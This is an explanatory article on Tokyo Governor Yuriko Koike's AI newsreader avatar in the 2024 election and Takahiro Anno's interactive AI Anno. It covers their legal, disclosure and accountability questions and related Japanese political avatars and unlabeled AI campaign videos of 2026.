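# AI Yuriko: the AI avatar of Tokyo Governor Yuriko Koike in the 2024 election

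## What AI Yuriko was and how the campaign used it

AI Yuriko (AIゆりこ) was an AI-generated video likeness of Yuriko Koike, the governor of Tokyo. It first appeared on Koike's X account on 13 June 2024, a week before the official campaign period began for the election in which she sought a third term. In a series called AI Yuriko News, the likeness played a newsreader and talked about the metropolitan government's work in videos of about ninety seconds. It was a recorded avatar, a synthetic likeness that delivers a prepared script, so viewers could reply to the posts but could not ask it questions.

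Most of the public evidence consists of Koike's own posts and a few short news items from June 2024, and the news items disagree on some details.

### Koike and the 2024 race

Koike was born in 1952 and worked as a television anchor before winning a seat in the upper house of parliament in 1992, according to *Tokyo Governor Yuriko Koike* (2025), a profile in the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun. She later served as environment minister and defence minister, became governor in 2016 and won again in 2020. She was the first woman to govern Tokyo, a city of 14 million people, according to AFP's *Tokyo governor race kicks off with birth rate pledges*.

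A record 56 candidates filed for the 2024 election, up from 22 four years earlier. Nearly half belonged to a single small party, and ABC News' *'We have to be wacky.'* reported that many were fringe figures or influencers looking for exposure. Koike's main rivals were Renho, a former member of parliament, and Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor with a large online following. All three ran as independents, though the governing Liberal Democratic Party backed Koike.

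*Candidates turn to social media in Tokyo governor race* (2024), a Jiji Press report published by Arab News Japan, describes how the main candidates all used social media to try to get noticed in a field of 56. Renho held live sessions in casual clothes and answered viewers' questions, Ishimaru posted photos of his stump speeches, and Koike posted AI Yuriko. Yoshimi Nakamura, who heads a think tank on politicians' use of social media, told Jiji that elections had become a form of entertainment in which people look for whatever creates a buzz.

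The date of the launch matters because Japan's Public Offices Election Act of 1950 separates political activity from election campaigning. Political activity covers most of what politicians do all year, such as explaining a policy, defending a record or announcing that they will stand. Japanese courts and officials interpret election campaigning as trying to win votes for a particular candidate in a particular election. Article 129 allows candidates to campaign only from the day they file until the day before the vote, which in 2024 meant 20 June to 6 July.

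On 13 June Koike could tell people on X what the city had done for parents, but could not ask them to vote for her on 7 July. In practice the line is blurry, because a flattering report on an incumbent's record a week before the official campaign period helps the incumbent even if it never mentions the election. From 20 June Koike could ask for votes openly, including on X, since Japan had lifted its ban on online campaigning by candidates more than ten years before.

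### The videos

Koike posted the first video shortly after announcing a bid for a third term. It looked like a news programme and covered income limits on childcare benefits, according to Arab News Japan's *Tokyo governor introduces AI Yuriko news* (2024). According to the text Koike's account posted under the video, the aim was to explain the metropolitan government's work to a wide audience in simple terms, and AI Yuriko would do the reporting because the governor was busy with official duties.

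That reason is only partly convincing. Someone still has to write and approve a ninety-second script, and reading it to a camera is the quick part, especially for a former anchor. An avatar does save filming time, which adds up if the videos are daily. But official duties still left Koike time to join fellow candidates Renho, Ishimaru and Toshio Tamogami, a former air force chief, at a press conference on 19 June and in a public debate on 24 June.

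SoraNews24 (2024) reproduced the Japanese text of three episodes. The first, of 13 June, has a hashtag for the abolition of income limits. Number 02 is about *bakusoku dejitaru-ka*, roughly "digitalisation at explosive speed". Number 04, which opens with a good-morning greeting for 15 June, is about men's childcare leave. The series was described as daily, and four episodes in three days is slightly more frequent than that. Tokyo Weekender (2024) also lists finances and care for the elderly as topics.

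The first post included a sentence beside the video labeling it as produced by generative AI. The texts of episodes 02 and 04 lack that sentence, but they include the hashtag #AIゆりこ and a note that AI Yuriko was reporting in place of Koike. A reader who came to the series late could learn from these that the newsreader was a stand-in with "AI" in its name, but not that the video itself was AI-made.

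None of the three texts mentions the election, the vote or Koike's candidacy. Episodes 02 and 04 both describe their subject as what the metropolitan government has done *so far*, but Tokyo Weekender described the topics as policies that Koike planned to carry out, and Jiji reported that AI Yuriko touted Koike's achievements and promoted her policies. Those descriptions are compatible with political activity in the legal sense, since a politician may promote policies at any time, but they suggest that viewers took the series as part of a bid for re-election.

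It is unclear whether new episodes appeared after 20 June. The last episode dated in the coverage is number 04, from 15 June. Tokyo Weekender still described the videos as daily in an article last updated on 20 June. Jiji's 29 June report uses the past tense and refers to one video from around the time of Koike's announcement. The series may have continued through the official campaign period or stopped just before it, when Koike became free to campaign openly.

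AFP reported that the avatar "speaks fluent English", but the three post texts are in Japanese and no other account of the launch mentions an English version. There may have been a separate English edition, or a mix-up with the mayor of Yokosuka, a city south of Tokyo, who had recently used AI to appear to speak English.

### Who ran it

Some accounts credit AI Yuriko to Koike's "office" and others to the campaign. The best evidence is a notice that Koike's account added to the text of episode 02: AI Yuriko was not a project of the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, and it used no tax money. (SoraNews24's English version has "not a business operation", which mistranslates *jigyō*, here a government project.)

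Tokyo Weekender described a similar notice, which went up about 24 hours after the launch to calm residents who thought their taxes had paid for the avatar. Its version adds that AI Yuriko was being developed and operated as part of Koike's "political plan". The phrase is odd in English and may well be a translation of *seiji katsudō*, "political activity", which the Public Offices Election Act allows politicians to carry out before the official campaign period. If so, the notice answered the complaint about public money and also classed the videos as legally permitted activity.

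According to Koike, her public office as governor did not run AI Yuriko, so "Koike's office" is accurate only if it means a private political office. "The campaign" is a fair loose description, although the campaign had not legally started when the first episodes went up. No source names the legal entity behind the videos, which could have been a support group, the local party that Koike founded, or some other body. At most, the evidence shows that Koike's political operation ran AI Yuriko through her own X account.

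The content was harder to separate from the government's own. Six days before the first episode, Koike held a press conference as governor. The slides, Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *東京都 知事記者会見* (2024), list a payment of 5,000 yen a month for every child up to 18, with no income limit. They also promote *ikugyō*, the city's new word for childcare leave, which drops the character for "rest" from the ordinary term. The government was offering up to 10 million yen towards the costs of each campaign or event that promoted the word. Episode 04 used *ikugyō* as a hashtag.

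Koike was also talking about abolishing income limits well before the election. In Jiji Press' interview *少子化対策に注力 知事選への態度明らかにせず* (2023), she cited the city's plan to drop the income limit on its support for high school tuition, which would make tuition free in practice for more families. The slogan of episode 02 also had an official counterpart. The slides for Koike's press conference of 2 August, Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *東京都 知事記者会見* (2024), have the word *bakusoku* above a chart showing the share of procedures available digitally rising from 5% in September 2020 to 78.9% in fiscal 2023.

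A resident who saw the governor's face in a news format, reporting on the government's programmes in its own vocabulary, could easily have mistaken the series for an official broadcast. That probably explains why Koike's side had to add the notice within a day or so. The series did not contradict the notice, which concerned only ownership and money, and an incumbent is entitled to talk about their record.

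### How a recorded avatar is made

The coverage contains no description of how Koike's team produced the videos. The usual process for a recorded avatar goes like this:

1. Somebody writes a script, or a language model drafts one and somebody edits it. The words do not change after this point.
2. A speech model turns the script into audio. Developers train or adapt the model on recordings of the person, which for a governor exist in bulk. The model works out how long each sound should last and how high its pitch should be, then generates the sound wave. Japanese is unforgiving here because pitch can distinguish words: in Tokyo speech *hashi* means "chopsticks" if the pitch falls and "bridge" if it rises.
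3. A video model animates the face. It starts from a photograph or from footage of the person and generates new frames with blinks, small head movements and changes of expression.
4. The lips have to match the audio. The model takes the sound in slices of a fraction of a second, predicts the mouth shape for each slice, and redraws the mouth accordingly. Some systems do this together with the face animation.
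5. An editor places the figure in front of a background, adds captions or graphics, and exports the file.

In *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*, a developer of AI video characters tried to identify the components of AI Anno, a rival candidate's avatar. The developer guessed that the voice came from a text-to-speech system with a voice model trained on the candidate's own speech. AI Yuriko's voice was probably made in a similar way, but this is an inference from how such avatars generally work.

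The flaws observers noticed fit the way the video was made. Tokyo Weekender called the likeness uncanny but said the movements were a little robotic and the figure did not quite blend into the rest of the video. SoraNews24 reported that the writer Hirotada Ototake found the intonation imperfect. Stiffness typically comes from the face animation, odd intonation from the speech model, and a visible seam around the figure from the final editing. These faults would have helped an attentive viewer in June 2024 recognise the video as synthetic, but they are a poor safeguard in general because they disappear as the tools improve.

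The coverage does not name the company that built the avatar, the software or the scriptwriter, and it does not give the cost. It is also unclear whether AI helped write the scripts, since Koike's statement that generative AI produced the video could refer only to the pictures and voice. Ryuichi Yoneyama, a member of parliament who criticised the videos, said at the time that he had no idea what they cost. Koike's side may have given these details to a Japanese newspaper without English-language outlets picking them up. But without a figure or a named payer, Koike's word is the only support for the assurance about tax money.

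### Views and votes

Each video got "millions of views", according to Tokyo Weekender, which gave no source for the number. The number is plausible, since X shows view counts on posts and the launch drew press attention abroad, but it is weak evidence of how many Tokyo voters watched.

X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can add several views. For video, X's standard is two seconds of playback with at least half of the player visible, while an episode of AI Yuriko News lasted about ninety seconds. The view count does not show whether viewers live in Tokyo, are old enough to vote or have Japanese citizenship. Arab News Japan covered the first episode from Dubai the next day, so some of the audience was clearly far from Tokyo. Two million views could come from well over a million people or from a few hundred thousand, and the share of them who could vote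 in the election is unknown.

Koike won the election on 7 July with 2,918,015 votes (42.8%), ahead of Ishimaru with 24.3% and Renho with 18.8%. In 2020 she had won 3,661,371 votes (59.7%). Her share fell by almost 17 percentage points and her total by about 743,000 votes, even though turnout rose from 55% to just under 61%.

Neither Koike's win nor the fall in support since 2020 shows whether AI Yuriko helped the campaign. The 2020 election took place during the pandemic, and many saw that landslide as an endorsement of Koike's response to it. In 2024 the opponents were different and stronger. Ishimaru had about 5,000 volunteers spreading the campaign on social media, and exit polls by NHK and the *Asahi Shimbun* put Ishimaru more than ten points ahead of Koike among voters in their teens and twenties. Young people were the most likely to see the avatar on X, but nobody knows what Koike's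 share among them would have been without it. To estimate that, a pollster would have needed at least to ask voters whether they had seen the videos and compare otherwise similar people who had and had not. The coverage of the election mentions no such survey.

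## Reactions to AI Yuriko and the question of whether it was a deepfake

No survey measured how viewers reacted to AI Yuriko, so the evidence is a handful of posts on X and a few remarks by journalists.

### Responses in June 2024

Hirotada Ototake, the writer who noticed the imperfect intonation, said it had made him chuckle a little. He was deputy head of First no Kai, a party with close ties to Koike, and had lost a parliamentary by-election less than two months earlier. Ryuichi Yoneyama, a lower house member from Niigata, saw "zero rationality in having AI speak" and wrote that Koike should speak with her own mouth. He belonged to the Constitutional Democratic Party, which backed Renho, so he also had a political reason to dislike the series.

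SoraNews24, which translated both comments, also reported what ordinary users wrote. Some thought the first video was a joke until they noticed it was on Koike's official account. One user called it ground-breaking and thought busy politicians could save time by using AI for pre-recorded media appearances. Another thought the busier the person, the better an avatar would suit them. A third compared the newsreader to "Mother", a fictional leader in a dystopian science fiction film. Tokyo Weekender opened its article with a similar joke about dystopia.

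These posts show a range of reactions, but not how common each view was. People who reply to a politician's posts are an unusual group. SoraNews24 also credits another website, My Game News Flash, for leading it to the story, so two sets of editors may have chosen which replies to include, and editors tend to pick funny and sharp ones.

Ototake's chuckle could mean that he approved of the series or found it a bit embarrassing, and a single reply on X isn't enough to tell which. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports a survey in which respondents rated particular ways a campaign might use AI. They rated how much each use worried them, whether it was how campaigns should act, and whether it made politics more interesting or got voters more engaged. The same person can easily find an avatar both worrying and interesting.

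Experts are even harder to find. The coverage quotes no scholar of elections, media or AI on AI Yuriko itself, though a Japanese newspaper may well have asked one. Several experts did comment on neighbouring subjects around that time:

- Yoshimi Nakamura, the think tank head who described elections as entertainment, also told Jiji Press that voters need the skills to judge whether a post is true and whether a policy is feasible. Arab News Japan carried this in the same article as a description of AI Yuriko, but Nakamura was talking about social media in general.
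- Ryosuke Nishida, an expert in politics and media at Nihon University, told ABC News that the point of the campaign's outrageous stunts was to get attention. That article was about things like the party that rented out its candidates' poster space.
- Kosuke Saito of Sophia University wrote about generative AI and elections in March 2024, three months before the first episode. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Can we trust the polls?*, Saito treated one AI-made video of an imagined future as an extension of ordinary negative campaigning, and worried more about uncertain information from anonymous sources. An example was a manipulated video of Kemal Kilicdaroglu, the main challenger in Turkey's 2023 presidential election.

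Part of the explanation may be that a sitting governor's AI newsreader was fairly tame compared with the campaign's other sideshows. *Vote-Casting and Campaign Chaos in the 2024 Tokyo Election* (2024), a review by a public opinion specialist, opens with the observation that the sideshows seemed to draw more attention than the candidates.

### Whether it was a deepfake

None of the critics quoted at the time called AI Yuriko a deepfake, but it used the same technique, in which software makes a realistic copy of a living politician say words she never spoke.

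Whether AI Yuriko was a deepfake depends on the definition. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, regardless of consent or intent. Many people use the word more narrowly, for a fake made without the subject's consent or in order to deceive. Journalists don't always use this narrower sense. For example, Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself you can too* is about an advert in which Andrew Cuomo used an AI likeness of himself while running for mayor of New York.

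AI Yuriko comes fairly close to looking real despite its visible flaws. A few seconds of it on a phone with the sound off would probably have passed for real footage, but ninety seconds with sound would have been less convincing. None of the quoted users reported mistaking the newsreader for Koike, but they were commenting on posts that identified it as AI, so their comments are weak evidence of what an uninformed viewer would have thought. Realism also matters under the 2026 labelling law, which exempts AI images with no risk of being mistaken for real footage, according to the Internal Affairs Ministry's outline.

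Consent is the easiest part of the deepfake question to settle. Koike clearly agreed to the use of her face and voice, since her own account posted the videos, explained them and kept posting them. It is unclear whether she read every script.

But consent only protects the person in the video. If Koike had posted the same episode without mentioning AI, she would still have consented to it, but viewers would have believed that she had sat in a studio and read the news. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has relied on a similar distinction. Gothamist's *As Hochul posts AI images of herself* (2026) describes her push to ban AI-generated campaign ads that target rivals while she used AI to promote herself, including on a poster that showed her in a black leather jacket. Her position is consistent, since she can agree to AI pictures of herself and her rivals haven't agreed to theirs. But it only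 works if viewers can tell that the pictures of her are AI-generated.

There is no sign that Koike's side intended to deceive anyone about the newsreader, since the name AI Yuriko identified it as AI. Whether the scripts were fair is a separate question, because an AI label only discloses how a video was made. A claim about childcare benefits needs the same checking whether Koike or her avatar reads it out.

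Koike's side disclosed the use of AI in the newsreader's name and in the text of the first post. No account of the launch mentions or rules out a label in the video itself, such as a caption that stayed on screen throughout.

The position of the label matters once people copy the video. A repost on X keeps the original account name and text, but if someone downloads the file and uploads it elsewhere, new viewers no longer see Koike's account, the statement about generative AI, the hashtag or the notice about tax money. They would know the newsreader was synthetic only if the name AI Yuriko appeared on screen or in the audio, or if they spotted the flaws themselves. A caption that overlaps the figure for the whole ninety seconds is much harder to remove than an opening title, which is easy to cut off.

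Users who initially thought the series was a joke relied on the account that posted it to work out that Koike was behind it. That account is the first identifying detail lost when someone downloads a copy.

An AI label has limited effect even when it stays on copies of a video. Shibuya, Nakazato and Takagi (2025) studied how people judge the accuracy of videos that carry a warning that they are AI-generated. According to a summary in slides published by Miyagi Prefecture, the warnings have some effect, but it varies from person to person, and people rely more on their existing beliefs than on the warning. Voters who already distrusted Koike might therefore have read the same label differently from those who admired her.

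Under the narrow definition, AI Yuriko was not a deepfake, because Koike agreed to it and her side identified it as AI. Under the EU's definition, the answer depends on how the video was presented. Viewers on Koike's account had plenty of reason to know that the newsreader was not authentic, but someone who saw a copy without that context might have taken it for the real governor. Such a copy would be close to a deepfake in the EU's sense, even if the video itself was unchanged.

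### Getting used to synthetic politicians

A more worrying possibility is that official avatars make it easier for other people to pass off fakes as real. This argument comes from analysis rather than from any of the quoted critics, though the users who joked about dystopia in 2024 may have had a similar worry.

Before June 2024, a Tokyo resident who noticed stiff gestures and odd intonation in a video of Koike had good reason to suspect a fake. After AI Yuriko, an official video could have the same flaws. AI Yuriko is also easier to fake than Koike herself, because a forger only has to match an avatar rather than a real woman whom voters have watched for decades, and the news format and name are simple to copy. The forger could even truthfully label the video as AI-generated, because the label wouldn't show who was behind it.

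The best defence of AI Yuriko is that voters were going to see AI-generated politicians anyway, and a labelled one from a known account is a fairly safe first encounter. It may also teach people to check who posted a video instead of trusting a face, as the users who suspected a joke did. This habit is useful, but it doesn't help someone who receives a copy from a friend without the label or account name.

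American experience suggests that people quickly get used to AI in campaigns. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a year before Cuomo's AI-assisted political advert, one like it would probably have seemed a controversial breach of many platforms' content standards. By the time his ran, it wasn't even the most talked-about AI video in politics that week, because President Trump and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, were using AI videos to mock their opponents. A Japanese AI newsreader seems unlikely to have contributed much to that change. People who are no longer shocked by AI videos also don't necessarily believe more fakes. To test whether official avatars have that effect, researchers would have to show them to some people, show ordinary videos to others, and compare how well each group spots forgeries.

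The general version of the objection therefore looks plausible but unproven, and AI Yuriko probably contributed little. The point about forgers is stronger because it doesn't require the whole public to change its habits. A forger would only need to fool the people who already knew that Koike had an avatar.

### A newsreader that takes no questions

Yoneyama complained that Koike should speak for herself. He gave no reason in the comment that SoraNews24 translated, but one good reason is accountability, since a recorded avatar can't be asked follow-up questions the way a person speaking in public can.

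Filmed advertisements and ghostwritten speeches are widely accepted in politics, but both require the politician to say the words. An aide may write a speech, but the politician has to deliver it, usually in front of people who can heckle or ask about it afterwards. An advertisement has no live audience, but the politician still has to read the script aloud, which is decent evidence that they know what is in it. With an avatar, Koike could in principle have approved an episode without reading any of it, and viewers had no way of knowing. In that respect AI Yuriko was most like a newsletter that staff write and a politician signs, except that a newsletter doesn't look and sound as if the politician is talking.

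Koike's account published the videos in her name, so she was responsible for every claim in them. Journalists could still question her in person, since she took part in a press conference and a debate that same month. This suggests that the avatar did little harm to accountability. The harm would grow if politicians had AI make their media appearances, as one user suggested, because pre-recorded appearances save time partly by preventing reporters from interrupting.

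Yoneyama's word "rationality" also raises the question of whether the avatar did anything that Koike couldn't do herself. Synthetic likenesses clearly have done so for other politicians. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes how Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, used an AI clone of his voice to deliver speeches from prison. Takahiro Anno's avatar in the same Tokyo race answered 8,600 questions from voters, far more than a candidate could manage alone. Koike was free to speak and could have read the scripts herself. The attention may have been reason enough for a campaign to use the avatar, but Yoneyama was right that there was otherwise little reason to.

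An AI version of a politician also gives opponents an easy way to insult that politician. Zohran Mamdani, Cuomo's rival in New York, responded to the AI advert by asking whether a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one.

### The advantage of holding office

Some residents complained about their taxes in June 2024, which was part of a wider objection about incumbency. An incumbent's avatar arguably blurs the line between government information and campaigning even if it is privately funded.

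The ninety-second video let Koike report on her own programmes as governor. Renho or Ishimaru could have built a newsreader too, but neither ran the metropolitan government, so they had no Tokyo programmes of their own to report on. The news format also helped Koike, because viewers who expect a campaign advertisement to be one-sided assume that a news bulletin has been through some kind of editor.

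However, incumbents have always campaigned on their record, and voters need to hear about it to judge it. Koike could have filmed herself at the same desk with the same script, and the line between official news and campaigning would have been blurred almost as much. Most of the problem therefore came from the news format and the timing, while AI mainly made it cheaper to produce an episode every day. It would have been better to state clearly in every video that it came from Koike's political side. A notice in the text of episode 02 partly did this, but the text of episode 04 left it out.

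The same blurring has happened in New York. According to Gothamist, Governor Kathy Hochul included an AI image of herself as a machine-gun-carrying Rambo in her January 2026 State of the State address, which is one of the governor's official duties.

Tokyo's government later avoided much of the difficulty by using fictional characters. In February 2026 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government launched the Tokyonauts, AI avatars that present official information in short videos on X, LINE, YouTube and Instagram. Their Japanese name, *Toseijin*, is a pun on the words for "metropolitan government" and "alien", and they were created by an artist known for Pokémon designs, including Pikachu. Koike may still get some credit for what they announce, but her face isn't in the videos, and the next governor can keep using them.

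## AI Anno and other avatars of Japanese politicians and governments

Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer and science fiction writer, ran for governor as an independent in the same election. His team built AI Anno, an interactive avatar that composed answers to questions from the public. Because the team wrote openly about how the avatar worked, far more is known about AI Anno than about AI Yuriko.

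### How AI Anno answered questions

Voters could type questions in the comments of a YouTube livestream, where a 3D character representing Anno answered around the clock. *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* says the character looks like one made in VRoid Studio, a program for making anime-style characters. By 25 June voters could also ask questions by phone, an option meant for people without YouTube or a social media account. The announcement of the number appears in *日記2024-06-25* (2024), a team member's diary that collects campaign posts.

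Three of the developers explained the system in a talk, which blu3mo, in *The Birth Story of AI Anno*, summarises. A question went through roughly these steps:

1. If the voter phoned, speech recognition software turned the spoken question into text. A YouTube comment was already text.
2. The system searched its stored documents for relevant passages, and a filter narrowed these down.
3. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote an answer from the passages that remained.
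4. A further check looked for hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up.
5. Speech software read the answer aloud. Because all this took time, the system also made short interjections while the caller waited.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, said in a talk transcribed on SayIt that callers heard a clone of Anno's voice. This made the phone line closer to a deepfake than the livestream, whose anime-style character viewers were unlikely to mistake for footage of Anno. Callers had no picture to show them that the voice was artificial, so the main safeguard was that the campaign advertised the number as AI Anno's.

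According to *【都知事候補 #安野たかひろ #AIあんの 】GPT-4o + LangChain によるカテゴリ生成とカテゴリ分類* (志水 [Shimizu], 2024), a post by one of the team's engineers, most of AI Anno's answers came from a 93-page policy document. Giving the model relevant passages makes it less likely to invent answers, because it can restate the text instead of relying on its training. However, it can still pick the wrong passage or misread the right one. When the document didn't contain enough information, AI Anno gave a fixed reply apologising and explaining that it was still learning and couldn't answer everything.

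The team then tried to reduce the number of unanswered questions. They used GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, to sort the questions by topic so that experts in each field could write model answers for AI Anno to use. The first attempt produced about 200 broad categories because GPT-4o processed only 15 questions at a time and kept creating new categories. A second pass merged these into seven, which a person then adjusted slightly.

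Shimizu doesn't say how many questions were in the pile, but the timings suggest roughly 4,000 to 6,000. Each question took two to three seconds to sort, and with ten running in parallel, the whole job took about 20 minutes. The estimate is crude, since the program repeated failed requests and some of the questions were probably jokes or duplicates. Still, it suggests that AI Anno may have given the fixed apology to around half of all questions or more.

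The total number of questions is uncertain. The developers' talk put it at about 7,400 in 16 days, while *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) gives the more familiar figure of 8,600 over a 17-day livestream. At the average rate, one extra day would account for fewer than 500 of the roughly 1,200 additional questions, so either the last day was unusually busy or the two counts include different things. The higher figure means AI Anno received a question about every three minutes, day and night. Neither figure shows how many people asked questions or how many of the answers were right.

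### One question put to both avatars

Shimizu's post includes one voter's question that apparently went unanswered. The stored text is slightly garbled, but the voter asked what Anno would do about congestion on roads run by the metropolitan government, and wanted "hard" measures, which in Japanese policy discussions means measures such as construction.

If the voter had asked in a comment under an episode of AI Yuriko News, any answer would have had to come from Koike's staff, either in writing or in a later episode about roads. Someone on Koike's side could have checked that episode's script beforehand, and every viewer would have heard the same version. The voter could have followed up only by posting another comment, which might have gone unanswered.

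AI Anno replied to voters within the same livestream or phone call. If a voter had asked about road building and the policy document covered it, GPT-4 would have written the answer from material Anno's team had prepared, and nobody on the team would have read it before the voter heard it. If the document didn't cover it, the voter would have heard an apology, and an expert might have written a model answer for the next person who asked.

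The voter could also have asked a follow-up, such as which road would come first, which a recorded avatar wouldn't allow. But the system would have drawn on the same documents, so follow-ups couldn't produce a commitment that Anno hadn't already made. Questioning AI Anno was a good way to find out what was in a long manifesto that few people would read in full, but a poor substitute for questioning Anno himself, who could think about an objection, change his mind or look uncomfortable.

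The two avatars also carried different risks. With AI Yuriko, the main risks were a one-sided script and unanswered questions. A factual mistake would at least have been the same for everyone, so a journalist could have found it and Koike's side could have corrected it once. AI Anno could make a different mistake each time. The traffic question shows how easily this could happen. The model that sorted it filed it under public transport, though the voter had asked about roads, and a similar mistake in the search step could have produced a fluent answer about buses. Other viewers might have noticed the mistake on YouTube, but on the phone only the caller would have heard it.

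Another source of error was that the manifesto kept changing, so an answer that was accurate when AI Anno gave it could be out of date by polling day. Anno had put the manifesto on GitHub, a site where software developers propose changes to each other's work, and invited the public to edit it. Schneier and Sanders report that he accepted 87 changes during the 2024 campaign. One added public funding for a vaccine for pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and he accepted it after a day.

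Anno was responsible for AI Anno's errors, just as Koike was for AI Yuriko's. But Koike could have approved every script, whereas Anno could only approve the system and its source material. He could sometimes have said truthfully that "the AI got it wrong," which made the excuse tempting. Schneier and Sanders argue that Anno remained accountable for the manifesto because he decided which suggestions to accept. He had no such final say over his avatar's individual answers. The sensible rule would be that the written manifesto overrides anything the avatar says, and that the campaign tells callers so.

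This difference may matter more for an incumbent. If an interactive AI Yuriko had invented a childcare payment, parents might have tried to claim it, since the governor runs the office that would pay it. The same mistake by AI Anno would have been an outsider's embarrassment. A fixed script was the safer choice for Koike, though no source gives her team's reasons.

### Anno's later career

Anno came fifth of 56 candidates with 154,638 votes, or 2.3%. *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* (Nishio, 2024) describes this as a record for a candidate in their thirties, and for one with no supporting organisation or experience in elected office. Koike received about 19 times as many votes.

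There is no good evidence that the avatar secured Anno's fifth place, though *Artificial intelligence and democracy* suggests it did by mentioning the 8,600 questions and the result in one sentence. Even if a different voter had asked each question and all of them had then voted for Anno, they would account for less than 6% of his votes. People who only watched the livestream or read about it may have been swayed too, but so may people who saw his posters or met his volunteers. The newspaper Tokyo Shimbun also profiled him as one of the main candidates, alongside Koike and Ishimaru, an advantage most of the 56 candidates lacked.

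In May 2025 Anno announced that he would stand for the upper house as leader of a new party, Team Mirai ("team future"). He called it a "baseless, fameless and fundless challenge", according to The Japan Times (2025). He won a seat that July, and the party received more than 1.5 million votes nationally. AI Anno also returned, and an election notice from Team Mirai invited voters to phone it with questions on the same number as in 2024. In February 2026 the party won 11 seats in the lower house, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026). By then it had other candidates, a national programme and public funding, so its success is even weaker evidence of the avatar's effect.

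Team Mirai mostly uses its newer tools to ask voters questions instead. In one, an AI interviewer asks people for their views on a bill and then probes their reasons. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the people who use such tools may not be typical, so he uses the results to discover opinions and doesn't count them as votes.

### Yokosuka's mayor and the "AI Mayor"

Yokosuka, a city south of Tokyo, used an avatar of its mayor, Katsuaki Uechi, for ordinary government communication. *Could Japan soon be governed by chatbots?* (Patrick, 2025) describes the lifelike avatar making speeches at a podium in English with a slight Japanese accent. Software alters the mayor's face so that his lips match the English words. The city posts the videos on its website and YouTube channel, and plans to use the avatar to spread information during disasters.

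Yokosuka's avatar, like AI Yuriko, is a recorded avatar of a serving politician, but the city runs it openly and it has a clearer purpose. Yokosuka hosts a large American naval base, and residents who don't read Japanese need to understand evacuation notices. Yoneyama's complaint that Koike should speak with her own mouth has less force when the audience doesn't share the politician's language. Mistranslation is a serious risk in an emergency, so someone fluent in English should check each script before the city publishes it.

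Michihito Matsuda, who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as "AI Mayor", proposed a much larger role for AI than Koike and Anno, who used it to present their policies. Under his proposal, citizens would register their views online and AI would turn them into decisions, using algorithms that anyone could inspect. Machines can't legally stand for office in Japan, so he runs as a "representative of AI" and wears a mask in his campaign videos. ABC News reported that his 2024 posters showed a metallic humanoid.

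Matsuda had tried this before, in a mayoral election in a Tokyo suburb. His poster showed a robot with a woman's face, and he came third, according to *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* (2022), a German essay on the ethics of AI. The essay also reports that voters in various countries told international media they might choose an AI because it would be neutral, rational and less open to corruption, and wouldn't need a pension. It points out that a man with his own political agenda was behind the robot. In 2024 Matsuda got nearly 3,000 votes, or about 0.04%.

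Unlike AI Yuriko, the robot on Matsuda's posters didn't copy a real person, so there was little danger that voters would mistake it for one. They could, however, misunderstand who would hold power if it won. That risk didn't arise with AI Yuriko, because nobody suggested that the AI newsreader would govern Tokyo.

### What Koike's government did next

Within months of the election, Koike's government was working with Anno. At a meeting of the city's AI strategy council on 5 December 2024, he introduced himself as a recently appointed adviser to GovTech Tokyo, a foundation that supports the metropolitan government's digital work (minutes, Tokyo Metropolitan Government, *第１回東京都 AI 戦略会議*, 2024). An interview summary on Nishio's website dates the first talks with Koike to around September and the formal appointment to November, but it is too rough to confirm the exact timing.

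Tang said Koike was so impressed by Anno's campaign that she brought him in to help with "broad listening", the use of software to collect and group large numbers of public comments. The city wanted his methods for hearing from residents, and there is no sign it wanted a talking avatar. Anno's main project was a call for ideas about Tokyo in the 2050s. One idea, from a child under ten, was for shoes that float in the air. People could post on X with a hashtag that means roughly "tell Yuriko for me", and 11,388 ideas arrived in the first three weeks, according to Tokyo Metropolitan Government slides.

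In slides for a national government panel, Anno said the approach increased comments a hundredfold and did in a day what used to take weeks by hand. He said officials also learned from the comments, for example that the city had overlooked support for young people and that residents thought of "safety and security" as two separate subjects, disasters and crime. These are an adviser's claims about his own project, but they are specific enough for the city to check.

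The city's own avatars, the Tokyonauts (都星人), followed on 20 February 2026. They are three fictional investigators from the planet Tosei who are based in central Tokyo, the western suburbs and the islands. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Meet Tokyonauts*, generative AI turns information the city has already published into short videos of the three chatting with each other.

This design keeps Koike's face out of the videos and raises no question of consent, and there is no real footage for the characters to resemble. The city openly owns them, so residents can tell that they are watching the government and not a politician's campaign. The city's launch material doesn't mention AI Yuriko, so it is unclear whether the city learned from the earlier avatar. The city's stated reason for the characters is the need to reach more people as social media and the volume of information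 grow.

The AI can still misstate a benefit rule. The Tokyonauts' videos also address common questions, but through conversation between the characters. A parent who wants to know whether a rule applies to their own child still has to contact the city.

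## Fake election videos of 2026 and Japan's AI labelling law

Koike, Anno and the mayor of Yokosuka all agreed to their avatars. AI videos that spread during the February 2026 lower house election showed made-up people supporting the prime minister and put two opposition leaders in a scene that never happened.

### Two videos from the February election

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the election at short notice. She dissolved the lower house on 23 January, the official campaign began on 27 January, and voting was on 8 February.

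On 28 January a video appeared on X in which AI-generated elderly women speak into an interviewer's microphone. One asks whether people have heard "Sanae-chan's" speech, which she found moving. Another says she wants people like her to clear the road that Takaichi hopes to walk. By 4 February the video had 1.84 million views and more than 20,000 likes, according to J-CAST News' *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか、国会で与野党が法案成立で合意* (2026), which draws on a report in the *Asahi Shimbun*.

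The first version, which had an AI label, had disappeared from the internet by 3 February. J-CAST doesn't say why. Copies without the label took its place, and the view count from 4 February is presumably for one of them, since the original had gone by then. If so, much of the audience saw a version without a label. It is unclear whether the original label was in the picture or, like AI Yuriko's, in the text of the post.

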